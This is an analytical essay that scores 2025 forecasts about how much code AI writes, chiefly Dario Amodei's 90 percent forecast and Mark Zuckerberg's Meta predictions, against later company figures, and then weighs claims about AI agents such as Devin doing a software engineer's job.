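Amodei made the forecast in answer to a question about jobs from Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations. Froman asked whether AI would let people do far more than they can now or leave everyone on the sofa collecting a basic income. Amodei expected a complicated mix of the two, and he used programming as an example because AI was making the most progress there. According to the Council's transcript, he said "we are not far from the world" where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and "I think we'll be there in three to six months". Looking a year ahead, he said only that "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it.

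He gave a percentage and a deadline, but he didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. He was more specific about what programmers would still have to do: decide what the app was for, settle the overall design, fit the new code to code that other people had written, and judge whether a design was secure. As long as such tasks remained, he expected AI to make programmers more productive, though he thought AI would eventually take over those tasks too.

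The deadlines were September 2025 for the 90 percent and March 2026 for "essentially all".

### From the deadline to the stock-market filing

The first verdicts appeared in September 2025. A column in The Information, headed "Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out", took Amodei to have meant 90 percent of all code. Its reporters asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, about the forecast, and Claude graded it F. Claude cited industry surveys and estimated that AI was generating about 40 percent of all code but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the reporters also spoke to Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the startup Julius AI. He would not have been surprised if AI was writing or first drafting 90 percent of front-end code, the part of a website or app that users see, but he thought the share was significantly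 lower for the code behind it.

That same month, Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He added that people thought his earlier forecast had failed because the company hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers. But 70 percent would have fallen short of the forecast, since people and other tools would still have been writing 30 percent of the code instead of 10.

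In October Amodei went further in a conversation with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce. He recalled his forecast and said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies Anthropic worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied "on many teams" and "not uniformly". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East left out that qualification in its headline, *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

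According to the same article, Amodei said that Anthropic's teams had become roughly ten times as productive. A 90 percent share would imply a tenfold gain only if engineers still wrote as much code by hand as before and the added code were as valuable as the old. Five months later, with a newer model, the median estimate among Anthropic's research staff was about four times.

That October, a little over seven months after the forecast, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, checked the claim. He concluded that AI was writing about 50 percent of the merged lines at Anthropic, and around 90 percent on a minority of teams. If the count included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts that someone runs once, the company-wide share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50, though he thought this was hard to measure. His post for Redwood Research also mentions an Anthropic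 employee who had claimed 90 percent for the whole company at a conference, which Greenblatt came to regard as "straightforwardly false".

Greenblatt based his 50 percent estimate partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so readers cannot check it. He had also expected the forecast to fail, which gave him a small stake in the answer. But figures that Anthropic published later suggest that his estimate was not too low. The company puts Claude's share of merged code in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80 percent in May 2026. If the share rose from 3 percent to 80 percent over that period, linear growth would put it at 44 percent in October 2025. Logistic growth, the S-shaped curve that the spread of a new tool often follows, would put it at 29 percent.

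The largest claim came in January 2026 from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code. He said AI had written all of his code for more than two months, without even small edits by hand. He had submitted 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before. For the rest of Anthropic, he put the share at "pretty much 100%". *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported his claim, but also quoted lower figures from an Anthropic spokesperson, who gave 70 to 90 percent for the company and about 90 percent for Claude Code's own code. Cherny's account is good evidence about his own code, but the spokesperson's range is better evidence about the rest of the company's.

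Two days before that article, Fortune (2026) judged the forecast "largely true" at Anthropic but wrong about code overall, because most other businesses had AI writing about 20 to 40 percent of their code. Its evidence about Anthropic was that Claude had written almost all of one product, Claude Cowork. Cherny's team built Cowork from scratch in about a week and a half, so it is a poor guide to how much code AI writes at a company with years of older code to maintain. Fortune also gave the deadline as six to nine months, which is later than the one Amodei set.

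### Amodei's ladder

Amodei gave his fullest defense in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, questioned him about how close AI was to doing software engineering. Patel pointed out that compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's text into instructions for the machine, already write all the lines that a computer runs. A count of lines therefore says little about how much more productive anyone has become. Amodei agreed. Of his forecast he said, "That happened, at least at some places", naming Anthropic and many people who use its models. He called the 90 percent mark "a very weak criterion" and said that people had mistaken it for a claim that the industry would need 90 percent fewer engineers. He set out the stages between the two:

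1. AI writes 90 percent of the lines of code.
2. AI writes 100 percent of the lines.
3. AI does 90 percent of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up computing environments, testing features and writing memos.
4. AI does 100 percent of the tasks that engineers have today, while engineers move on to new, higher-level work such as managing the AI.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90 percent.

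He expected every stage to arrive, and quickly. (A month earlier he had made a separate forecast about end-to-end engineering.)

The ladder is a fair answer to anyone who thought the original forecast was about layoffs. Amodei had said from the start that programmers would still have work to do, and in October 2025 he argued that a company where Claude writes 90 percent of the code needs just as many engineers, or more. But the main critics, Greenblatt and The Information, disputed the lowest rung, the share of code itself, rather than his view of layoffs.

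Amodei's original 2025 forecast did not use the phrase "lines of code." His use of it in the February 2026 ladder is the best evidence that he wants the forecast scored by lines.

### The 2026 figures

Anthropic's figure for May 2026, about fourteen months after the forecast, was more than 80 percent of merged lines. The company's attribution has gaps, so the true share may already have reached 90 percent, but Anthropic would presumably have published "more than 90 percent" if its own measure had supported it.

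In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, it told the American securities regulator that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September, eighteen months after the forecast. Anthropic repeated the claim in November in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

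A company is legally liable for material misstatements in such a filing, so the number deserves more trust than a remark on stage, but it is still imprecise. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes. Anthropic also does not make clear how much of the code goes into production without human corrections, and it warns investors that no third party has verified several of its internal metrics.

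Another number in the filing suggests that Claude's true share may be well above 90 percent. Between July and September 2026, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude had written 90 percent of it, the remaining tenth would be more than 4.5 times what an engineer contributed in 2024, which is hard to believe when engineers now mostly direct and review. Claude's share would have to be about 98 percent for the remainder to be no larger than the 2024 amount. This calculation assumes that both numbers count code in the same way, which is uncertain because the filing doesn't define "contribution". Auto-generated files could also make up part of the remainder.

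### Whose code he meant

Greenblatt scored the forecast as applying only to Anthropic and called this the charitable interpretation. The idea is that if AI was not writing 90 percent of the code at a company that builds coding agents and gives them to all its engineers, it was surely not doing so across the whole profession.

Some readers doubt that the forecast is easiest to meet at Anthropic. In a review of predictions for 2025, Jessica Taylor graded it "False in the relevant sense", arguing that a count of lines is not a relevant measure. In *Dario Amodei*, a discussion thread about that verdict, a commenter defended lines as a natural measure of the amount of code. The commenter also expected AI's share to be highest at firms doing routine work, where most code is a small variation on an established pattern, and much lower at firms creating something new. The commenter granted that Anthropic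 has extra reasons to use its own product and faces the lowest barriers to doing so, but concluded that Amodei was probably wrong.

The objection has some support. In April 2026, the mid-sized business-software company that He and colleagues studied was labelling about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-written. A month later, Anthropic claimed only that AI had written "more than 80 percent" of its merged lines. Pull requests and lines are different units, so the comparison does not prove that the ordinary company was ahead, but it makes it unsafe to assume that Anthropic led everyone.

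Evidence from other companies counts against Amodei's forecast even without extrapolating from Anthropic. Google, which was building and promoting its own AI coding tools, reported that AI generated 50 percent of its new code in the fall of 2025. AI could have written 90 percent of all code at that time only if companies like Google were rare laggards, and nothing suggests that they were.

There is also a good case that Amodei meant all code. Froman's question was about employment in general, and Amodei went on to say that AI would eventually do everything people do "in every industry". Listeners also understood him that way. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) reported the forecast that week as "90% of all the code produced". Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, publicly disagreed and offered 20 to 30 percent instead, which would be an odd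 reply to a claim about one AI company's engineers.

On the other hand, Amodei introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", and Anthropic could most directly observe its own work and that of its customers. He may have generalized from what he saw there, but the audience at the Council had no way of knowing that he meant only Anthropic, if he did. The all-code reading fits his words better, but the Anthropic reading is worth scoring because it is the only one with good published numbers.

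Amodei's later version, "at least at some places", is too weak to score as a forecast, because by that standard it had probably come true before he made the original forecast. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, said that AI tools wrote 95 percent or more of the code at roughly a quarter of the startups in its Winter 2025 group, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Those startups were in the program at about the time Amodei spoke.

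### The result by scope and measure

The table tests the 90 percent forecast at each date. "All useful code" means merged code plus scripts and experiments that served some purpose. Where no figure exists for the exact month, the table gives the nearest one and its date.

| Whose code | Measure | At six months (September 2025) | At twelve months (March 2026) | Latest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
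| All professional code | Merged lines | No. Perhaps 20–25%, from a weak estimate | No. About 20–40% at most businesses in January, unit not given | No evidence for the total. Google alone reported 75% of new code in April 2026 |
| All professional code | All useful code | No. Perhaps 40%, from the same weak estimate | No evidence | No evidence |
| Anthropic | Merged lines | No. About 50% in October | Probably not. 70–90% in January, unit not given, and over 80% in May | Probably yes. Over 90% of "contributions" in September 2026 |
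| Anthropic | All useful code | Unclear. Nearer 90% than 50% in October | Probably yes, but no figure for the month | Yes, if the leaders' estimate of 90% or more is right (mid-2026) |
| Some Anthropic teams | Merged lines | Yes. About 90% on a minority of teams in October | Yes. About 90% for Claude Code in January, unit not given | Yes. A company average over 90% requires it |
| Some Anthropic teams | All useful code | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

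For teams where AI wrote at least 90 percent of merged lines, the missing figures in the last row would almost certainly be higher, since AI tends to write more of the throwaway code. The missing figures for all professional code matter more. Nobody measures the share of the world's code that AI writes, and the best outside study of it covered one programming language and stopped at the end of 2024.

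At the six-month deadline, the forecast was clearly right only for selected teams. It was wrong for professional code as a whole, on either measure, and for Anthropic's merged lines. Only the result for all useful code at Anthropic is uncertain, because it depends on how many one-off scripts a scorer counts.

### How large the miss was

Greenblatt's figure of about 65 percent by month six assumes a median of 4.5 months. The event did not happen in time on the Anthropic merged-lines test, which gives Amodei a Brier score of 0.42 and a log score of −1.51. The all-code reading gives the same scores. The some-teams reading needed no foresight, but it would give him good scores of 0.12 and −0.62.

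Greenblatt guessed that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. He says he predicted the miss but does not give the probabilities he held beforehand, so the figures here are inferred from his guess. A lead of exactly 1 bit at the six-month deadline would mean he gave the miss a 70 percent chance, twice Amodei's 35 percent. A lead of 1.2 bits would mean 80 percent. Even a sceptic who was certain of the miss would have gained only 1.5 bits, because Amodei's forecast already gave it a 35 percent chance.

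Scoring Amodei's forecast at 65 percent is generous, because he was probably more confident than that. Suppose his beliefs about the date followed a lognormal curve, a common choice for waiting times because it cannot go below zero and allows for long delays. A curve with its median at 4.5 months and 65 percent of its probability by month six has 29 percent before month three. That leaves only 36 percent for the three-to-six-month range he named, which seems too low. If he was 90 percent sure it would happen by month six, his Brier score is 0.81, and a sceptic who gave the event 20 percent leads by 3 bits instead of 1.2.

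A score at month six also doesn't measure how late the event was. Greenblatt expected Anthropic to reach 90 percent between nine and fifteen months after the forecast (December 2025 to June 2026). Anthropic's published figures suggest that it did so between May and September 2026, at month fourteen to eighteen, or earlier if the attribution system was missing many of Claude's lines. Greenblatt's range may therefore have been slightly early as well, although he was far closer than Amodei. On the lognormal curve, Amodei would have given only about a 6 percent chance to anything later than month fourteen.

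If his median forecast was 4.5 months, the milestone came about 9.5 to 13.5 months late at Anthropic. It took 14 to 18 months, so progress ran at 25 to 32 percent of the pace he expected (4.5/18 to 4.5/14). Using the full six months instead raises this to 33 to 43 percent, still well below the roughly 65 percent that AI Futures Project calculated for its own scenario. No one has yet shown that the milestone has been reached for all professional code, so that delay can't be calculated.

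The twelve-month remark receives only a small penalty. "We may be" implies a probability of perhaps 25 or 30 percent, and by March 2026 AI was not writing essentially all of the merged code at Anthropic, let alone elsewhere. Cherny could say by then that AI wrote all of his code, but one engineer's code is not enough to make a forecast about "a world" true. The Brier score is between 0.06 and 0.09, and the log score is around −0.4 or −0.5.

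### Whether Amodei admitted the miss

Missing one six-month forecast is ordinary, and Greenblatt was more troubled by what Amodei said after the date passed than by the aggressive date.

Amodei did not say in any of the three later statements that the forecast had missed its deadline. In September 2025 he gave a range that was mostly below 90 percent and suggested that his critics had confused code with jobs. In October he called the forecast "absolutely true" and narrowed the claim only after Benioff asked what it covered. In February 2026 he said that what he forecast had happened at Anthropic, but not when, though a company spokesperson had put the share at 70 to 90 percent about two weeks earlier. He also said he had made the forecast "eight or nine months ago", when it had been eleven. This error was probably innocent, but it made the forecast look better by moving the end of its six-month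 window from September to November or December 2025.

Each statement does contain a qualification: "70, 80, 90", "on many teams", "at least at some places". Greenblatt acknowledges this and notes that people often misquote Amodei, but he doesn't blame journalists for reporting "absolutely true" at face value. He advises putting little trust in Amodei's offhand remarks when no official document backs them, especially where Anthropic gains from an impression of fast progress. He thinks the company should formally publish the share and explain exactly how it counted.

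Anthropic has since done part of this. The footnote to its May 2026 figure separates merged lines from its leaders' broader estimates, which is much the same distinction Greenblatt had drawn eight months earlier. The footnote corrects the number but does not mention the forecast. Amodei could now say, based on the company's own figures, that Anthropic reached 90 percent about a year later than he had expected, and that he had been too optimistic about everyone else. He would lose little by saying so, since going from the low single digits to 90 percent in eighteen months is still very fast.

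## Scoring other forecasts of code share

Mark Zuckerberg made two similar forecasts about Meta the month after Amodei made his. Anthropic eventually published figures that could test Amodei's forecast, but Meta does not appear to have published the number that would test Zuckerberg's. Both of Zuckerberg's statements became public on 29 April 2025, so a scorer should treat them as one opinion expressed twice.

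### Zuckerberg's two statements

Zuckerberg made one of these forecasts on stage with Satya Nadella at LlamaCon, a conference about Meta's Llama models. Meta's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg and Satya Nadella* (2025) dates the event to 29 April. After Nadella gave his figure of 20 to 30 percent for Microsoft, Zuckerberg said he had no comparable number for Meta, but GeekWire (2025) quotes him as betting that "in the next year, probably, I don't know, maybe half the development" would be done by AI instead of people. That made the deadline the end of April 2026. He seems to have been talking about Llama, not the whole company. R&D World took him to mean the engineering work on future Llama models, and GeekWire also linked the remark to Llama.

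"Development" is harder to interpret. Half is a modest forecast if the word means code, but a much stronger one if it means all engineering work, including design, debugging and running experiments. Data on code share could not test the stronger forecast.

The other statement is more precise. Zuckerberg told Patel, in *Mark Zuckerberg*, that he "would guess" that sometime in the next 12 to 18 months AI would write "most of the code that's going toward these efforts". The latest date for this is the end of October 2026. He described a system that takes a goal, runs tests, finds problems and writes better code than a very good member of the team, and said he did not mean autocomplete.

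"These efforts" refers to a small part of Meta. Zuckerberg had just explained that the company was building a coding agent and a research agent to advance "Llama research specifically", not a general tool for developers. He could have meant the research itself or the work of building the agents, and Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* takes him to mean the second. Its headline is too broad on either reading, as is the interview's own title, "AI will write most Meta code in 18 months". *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him at some length but has an ellipsis where he limited the claim to Llama research. A scorer who relied on any of these would test the forecast on the wrong code.

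Meta's newer models are called Muse, so the natural scope in 2026 is Meta's language-model research under either name.

### The scores he could get

Redwood Research assigned Amodei's forecast a 65 percent probability of coming true by the end of his range. Treating Zuckerberg's range the same way gives him a Brier score of 0.12 if his forecast came true and 0.42 if it did not. Zuckerberg's "I would guess" may indicate less confidence than Amodei's "I think we'll be there". At 55 percent, Zuckerberg's score would be 0.20 if the forecast came true and 0.30 if it did not.

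Zuckerberg's "maybe half" is an estimate of a quantity, so it needs to be scored differently. If half was his median, he thought the share was as likely to end up above half as below it, and his Brier score for "at least half" is 0.25 whatever happened. The missing figure for the actual share would still let us measure his error. For example, if the share was 75 percent, he was 25 points too low.

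### What is known about Meta

Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, gave the most relevant official numbers in January 2026. According to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026), she said output per engineer had risen 30 percent since the start of 2025, largely because of coding agents, and that "power users" had increased their output by 80 percent in a year.

If output means lines of code, and engineers were still writing as much by hand as before, AI would be writing 23 percent of the code overall (0.3/1.3) and 44 percent of the power users' code (0.8/1.8). But this method can underestimate the share when AI replaces handwritten code. At the company He and colleagues studied, it would give 52 percent instead of about 90. Meta's 30 percent increase is therefore compatible with AI writing well over half of the code.

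Six months later, in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said that AI was helping teams develop products faster. Li listed payments for other companies' AI models among the main reasons for rising costs. Neither said in their prepared remarks what share of code AI wrote.

Leaked targets come closer to the forecast. People Matters and *Meta is pushing employees to use AI* relay a Business Insider report on internal Meta documents. In the organization responsible for Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger, 65 percent of engineers were supposed to write more than 75 percent of their committed code with AI in the first half of 2026.

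Even if Meta met this target, AI might not have written most of the organization's code. If every engineer commits the same amount of code and the 35 percent of engineers not covered by the target use no AI, the AI share could be as low as 0.65 × 0.75, or 49 percent. That minimum rises to 60 percent if the engineers who meet the target produce 80 percent of the code, and falls to 38 percent if they produce half. Code written "using AI" may also include autocomplete, which Zuckerberg excluded.

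Another target was for 55 percent of code changes in the central product organizations to be "Agent-Assisted". This is closer to what Zuckerberg described, but it counts changes, not lines, and an agent may have written only part of an assisted change. If assisted changes were larger than others by the same ratio as at He and colleagues' company, 66 lines to 41, they would contain 66 percent of all lines, and agents would have to write about three-quarters of those lines to reach half of the total.

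Both targets are for product teams, not language-model research. A third target, for the Scalable Machine Learning division, was 50 to 80 percent AI-assisted code by February 2026. A senior engineering manager there noted, "We are not tracking this via metrics." If other teams didn't track it either, Meta may not know what share of its code is AI-assisted.

Mann, in *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation*, reports that Meta also set strict limits on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in its applied AI engineering division, which was building in-house replacements for them. Meta worried that the tools' output could get into its own training data, and in one memo it told teams to pause some tasks that used them. The limits may have lowered the AI share of code among the engineers to whom the forecast most directly applies. They also suggest that those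 engineers were using the tools heavily, since Meta was trying to keep employees from relying on them too much.

Meta was meanwhile promoting its own agent, MetaCode. Mann's *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI* describes a memo asking engineers across the company for at least one code change a week. The purpose was to improve Meta's models, so that minimum is a poor measure of how much engineers used AI overall.

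### The missing number

Meta could settle the forecast by publishing a single sentence like this hypothetical one: "In October 2026, AI agents wrote 62 percent of the lines merged into the code we use to develop our Muse models, not counting autocomplete."

Leaving out any part of that sentence could make the verdict uncertain again. If the 62 percent included autocomplete, agents might have written 45 percent and autocomplete the other 17. If the figure covered all of Meta, it would be weak evidence about model research. For example, if research accounted for 5 percent of Meta's code, AI could write 62 percent of the company's code by writing 65 percent of everything else and none of the research code. That is very unlikely, but the company-wide figure alone would not rule it out.

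A figure below half for merged code would not be enough to score the forecast either. "Code that's going toward these efforts" could include experimental scripts, and researchers write a lot of those. Meta would then also have to publish a figure that included the scripts, and it would probably be higher. A figure above half for merged code would almost certainly be enough on its own.

Scoring the timing would require monthly figures from Meta. Google reported that AI was generating half of its new code in the fall of 2025, about six months after Zuckerberg spoke. If Meta's researchers reached half at the same time, they were about nine months ahead of the midpoint of his range, and Zuckerberg would have been too cautious, the opposite of Amodei's mistake. Google's figures don't separate agents from autocomplete, though, so Meta could have reached half later on the stricter test.

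The forecast probably came true. By May 2026, the published shares were above 80 percent at Anthropic and 75 percent at Google, which is comparable to Meta in size and has plenty of old software to maintain. Meta's language-model researchers had agents available and managers pushing their use, so it would be surprising if their share were still below half at the end of October. But this is an inference from other companies, which count code differently, so the forecast cannot be formally decided.

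A clear success would not show that Meta's research had sped up much, and Zuckerberg did not claim that it would. He told Patel that Meta's advertising team already had more good ideas than it could test, because it lacked enough computing power and enough groups of users. More AI-written code would not remove either limit.

### A sceptic's forecast

Sceptics of AI coding seldom predict what share of code AI will write by a given date. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* (2025) argued after the six-month deadline that the 90 percent forecast was nowhere near coming true. It cited a survey in which 46 percent of developers did not trust the accuracy of AI output, but developers can use a tool heavily without trusting it. The article judged only the present, so it contains no forecast to score.

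Arvind Krishna of IBM replied to Amodei in March 2025 that "20-30% of the code could get written by AI", not 90 percent. His reason, according to Fore, was that complicated uses where automated programming made no sense were as numerous as simple ones where it did.

Krishna set no deadline, but he was answering Amodei, so one option is to apply Amodei's deadline of six months. The table compares the midpoint of Krishna's range, 25 percent, with Amodei's 90 percent, using the estimates for September and October 2025 from the previous section.

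| Code counted | Estimated AI share | Krishna's error | Amodei's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All code that reached production | 20–25% | 0–5 points | 65–70 points |
| All code generated | 40% | 15 points | 50 points |
| Anthropic's merged lines | 50% | 25 points | 40 points |
| All useful code at Anthropic | Probably over 70% | Over 45 points | Under 20 points |

Krishna was closer on three of the four counts, including merged lines at Anthropic, where Amodei should have had the advantage. Claude made the first two estimates, which are weak, but they would have to be very wrong to change which forecaster was closer.

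Krishna's flat "not 90%" is fairly read as a probability of about 5 percent that AI would write 90 percent of all code by September 2025. That gives him a Brier score close to 0, against 0.42 for Amodei, and he leads Amodei by 1.4 bits on the log score. This is a small achievement, because most people would have bet against so large a change in six months.

Krishna may instead have meant 20 to 30 percent as a lasting limit. His reason suggests this, because it was about what AI coding is suited to, not how fast companies would adopt it. Google passed 30 percent within weeks of his remark and was at 75 percent a year later. He may still be right about the world's code as a whole, but 30 percent now seems unlikely to be the most that AI can write.

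Scorers should read sceptics' forecasts as charitably as enthusiasts'. Scoring Amodei only on Anthropic's code uses the scope most favorable to him, and assigning Krishna's forecast a six-month deadline uses the date most favorable to him. A scorer who makes either choice should also report the less favorable reading.

### A loose deadline and a later one

Matt Garman's 24 months ran out in 2026, but a scorer can't mark him wrong because he added "or some amount of time". A code share also doesn't directly measure his remark that most developers might not be coding by then. The company in He and colleagues' paper had roughly four unlabelled pull requests per developer each month. If that is typical of places where AI use is very high, most developers had not stopped coding.

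Taylor G. Lunt's forecast is not due until the end of 2027. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Lunt as saying that AI will not "substantially speed up software development projects" by then. The forecast is about speed, so it could come true even if AI wrote nearly all code.

The figures so far are mixed. The 30 percent rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues found supports Lunt's forecast if 30 percent is not substantial. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff estimated for themselves counts against it, though the company believes that estimate is too high. Lunt's example, that developers will not be making games of 2025 quality in a month by July 2027, is easier to test.

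### Verdicts

The scores for Zuckerberg's second row use a probability of 65 percent.

| Forecast | Deadline | Verdict | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025: AI does about half of development, probably for Llama | April 2026 | Cannot be decided. Probably at least half if "development" means code | 0.25 either way, if half was his median |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025: AI agents write most of the code for Llama research efforts | October 2026 | Cannot be decided. Probably true | 0.12 if true, 0.42 if false |
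| Krishna, March 2025: AI writes 20–30% of code, not 90% | None given. September 2025 if borrowed from Amodei | True on one reading. Probably false as a lasting limit | About 0 for rejecting 90% by September 2025 |
| Garman, 2024: most developers may not be coding | About 24 months, "or some amount of time" | Cannot be decided | None |
| Lunt, 2025: AI does not substantially speed up software projects | End of 2027 | Not yet due. Evidence mixed | None yet |

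## Scoring dates for autonomous software engineers

A prediction that AI will do the job of a "mid-level engineer" is harder to score than one about the share of code AI writes. Once a scorer has settled whose code to count and how, a company can publish a code share as a single number, but nobody publishes the percentage of a job that AI can do. Besides writing code, software engineers work out what a vague request means, choose between designs, review colleagues' changes and find out why a server failed overnight. Companies also draw the line between junior and mid-level engineers in different places. "End to end" is a little more precise, because it means that AI takes a task from the request to working software, but it doesn't specify which tasks or how often AI has to succeed.

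Forecasts also differ in whether they predict that AI will be able to do a software engineer's job or that it will be doing it. Zuckerberg spoke in January 2025 of having an AI that could work as an engineer, while Amodei spoke a year later of the model doing the work. A company can have a capable system for months before its engineers change how they work, so a forecast about ability should come true earlier than one about use.

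### What the evidence can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually graded automatically. SWE-bench, a widely quoted coding benchmark, consists of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. The AI writes a change, and tests check whether it works. A high score shows that AI can fix a clearly described problem, but not that the project's maintainers would accept the fix. METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's research, cites this result as a caution.

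Benchmarks with more realistic tasks still have this problem. OpenAI built its GDPval benchmark from professional work across the economy, with help from hundreds of experts, and AI models were beating humans on it soon after its release. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* uses this example to argue that benchmarks are a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do a job.

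METR's time horizon puts AI and people on the same scale. METR times skilled people on each task and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The measurements cover more than a hundred software tasks, some hours long. But the human time depends on who does the task, since someone who knows a codebase may need far less time than someone new to it. METR also acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, so estimates for the strongest models are imprecise.

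Single projects and company accounts are closer to real work, but they are published selectively. A striking project shows that AI managed something once, but not how many similar attempts failed. A company's own figures may cover thousands of tasks, but the company chooses what to measure and outsiders can seldom check the figures.

### Devin, the "first AI software engineer"

In March 2024 the startup Cognition introduced an agent called Devin. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) described it as fully autonomous and wrote that it could carry out engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions and had completed real jobs from the freelancing site Upwork. The Daily Star reported in *Meet Devin, the AI software engineer* (2024) that Devin had also passed practical engineering interviews at AI companies. On a random quarter of SWE-bench, Devin resolved 13.86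 percent of the issues without help. The best earlier result was 1.96 percent, or 4.80 percent for models told which files to edit.

These claims were about the present, so a scorer needs a way to test them but doesn't need a probability. Cognition gave only a select group early access to Devin, which did not go on general sale until December 2024.

Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, gave Devin 20 tasks from their work at the research lab Answer.AI. Devin succeeded at 3 and failed at 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive. It succeeded at its first two tasks, moving data from one application to another and building a planet tracker for a user who gave all his instructions by phone. Its only success in the other 18 was a set of research notes with sample code that was not fully correct. The team found no pattern that predicted which tasks would work. Devin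 also tended to keep going when it should have stopped, and spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service did not support. One team member worked through its attempts at a feature for several hours, gave up, and wrote the feature himself in about 90 minutes.

Another user, tuliren, spent $212 trying Devin on ten tasks at the AI company Liquid AI (*Testing Devin*, 2024). Devin fully succeeded at the simplest task and partly succeeded at one other.

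Across both trials, Devin fully succeeded at 4 of 30 tasks, or 13 percent, almost exactly its SWE-bench score. The match is partly luck. With only 30 tasks, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 30 percent, and Cognition had probably changed Devin since March. But the result suggests that Cognition's score was fair and that the exaggeration was in calling Devin a software engineer. The launch announcement already contained enough evidence to reject that description, since it reported a score that left 86 percent of the issues unresolved.

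An agent can evidently be worth paying for long before it can do an engineer's job. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (tuliren, 2025) compares Devin to having three to five interns per engineer, and by April 2025 tuliren had bought a $500-a-month subscription for personal projects. Five was about the limit because an engineer had to finish Devin's work, and Devin still failed when a task became slightly more complex.

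### Zuckerberg's mid-level engineer

Zuckerberg's forecast for 2025 was less definite than most headlines suggested. On Joe Rogan's podcast, he spoke of an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" and "can write code", but said it would be really expensive to run at first (Nolan, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI engineer to help with coding tasks*). On an earnings call later that month, he said he did not expect an AI engineer to be "extremely widely deployed" in 2025. He thought it would start to become possible that year, with a more dramatic change in 2026 and beyond (Meta, 2025).

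Engadget accused Mark Zuckerberg of moving the goalposts in April 2025, when he predicted that AI would write most of the code for Llama research within the next 12 to 18 months. The accusation is partly unfair, because in January he had already distinguished between having an AI coding system and using it widely.

The test is therefore whether Meta or a competitor had an AI by the end of 2025 that could work at this level, even at great expense. If the job is to write code to someone else's instructions, the answer is probably yes. Cherny says that AI wrote all of his code in the last weeks of 2025. But a manager can usually leave a mid-level engineer alone with a project for days or weeks. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest 2025 model in METR's January 2026 table, falls far short of that, with a 50 percent success rate on tasks that take people roughly five hours.

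If "probably" means 65 percent, Zuckerberg's Brier score is 0.12 on the looser reading and 0.42 on the stricter one. I think the stricter reading fits better. Engineers' levels mostly reflect how much supervision they need, so "mid-level" would add little if he only meant that AI could write good code.

In July 2026 Zuckerberg told staff at an internal meeting that the development of agents over "at least the last four months", a period that began around March, had not accelerated as Meta expected, according to a Reuters report in Aaj TV's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026). He was referring to expectations from January and February 2026, so the remark was not an admission that this forecast had failed. In those months Meta's executives were very optimistic about tools such as Claude Code and began planning a reorganization. In May the company laid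 off about 10 percent of its staff and moved roughly 7,000 people to AI-focused teams.

Zuckerberg's words are also compatible with rapid progress, since a trend can continue at a fast pace without accelerating. The Decoder's *Meta's AI agent push is moving slower than Zuckerberg planned* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said Zuckerberg was talking about the whole industry, not Meta's own AI work. Wang is not neutral, because his division builds Meta's models.

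The remark is still weak evidence against the stricter reading of the 2025 forecast. If AI had been able to do a mid-level engineer's job since 2025, a company that reorganized itself around agents should have seen some of the benefit by July 2026, but Zuckerberg said its bets on the new structure had not yet succeeded. He expected more significant benefits within three to six months, between October 2026 and January 2027.

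### Altman's agents and Dean's junior engineer

In a January 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that OpenAI believed the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change the output of companies. His prediction covered agents in general, but the best evidence comes from coding. Claude Code's revenue in 2025 shows that businesses were paying for agents. Meta credited agents with most of a 30 percent rise in output per engineer, which was a material change at one software company. Neither shows that agents changed the output of companies in general, and Altman did not say how many companies he had in mind.

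Treating "may" as 30 percent gives Altman a Brier score of 0.49 if the forecast came true and 0.09 if it did not, so he would be penalized for being right. This is a known drawback of hedging, but most of the penalty here comes from the scorer's guess about what "may" meant, so I would not count it against him.

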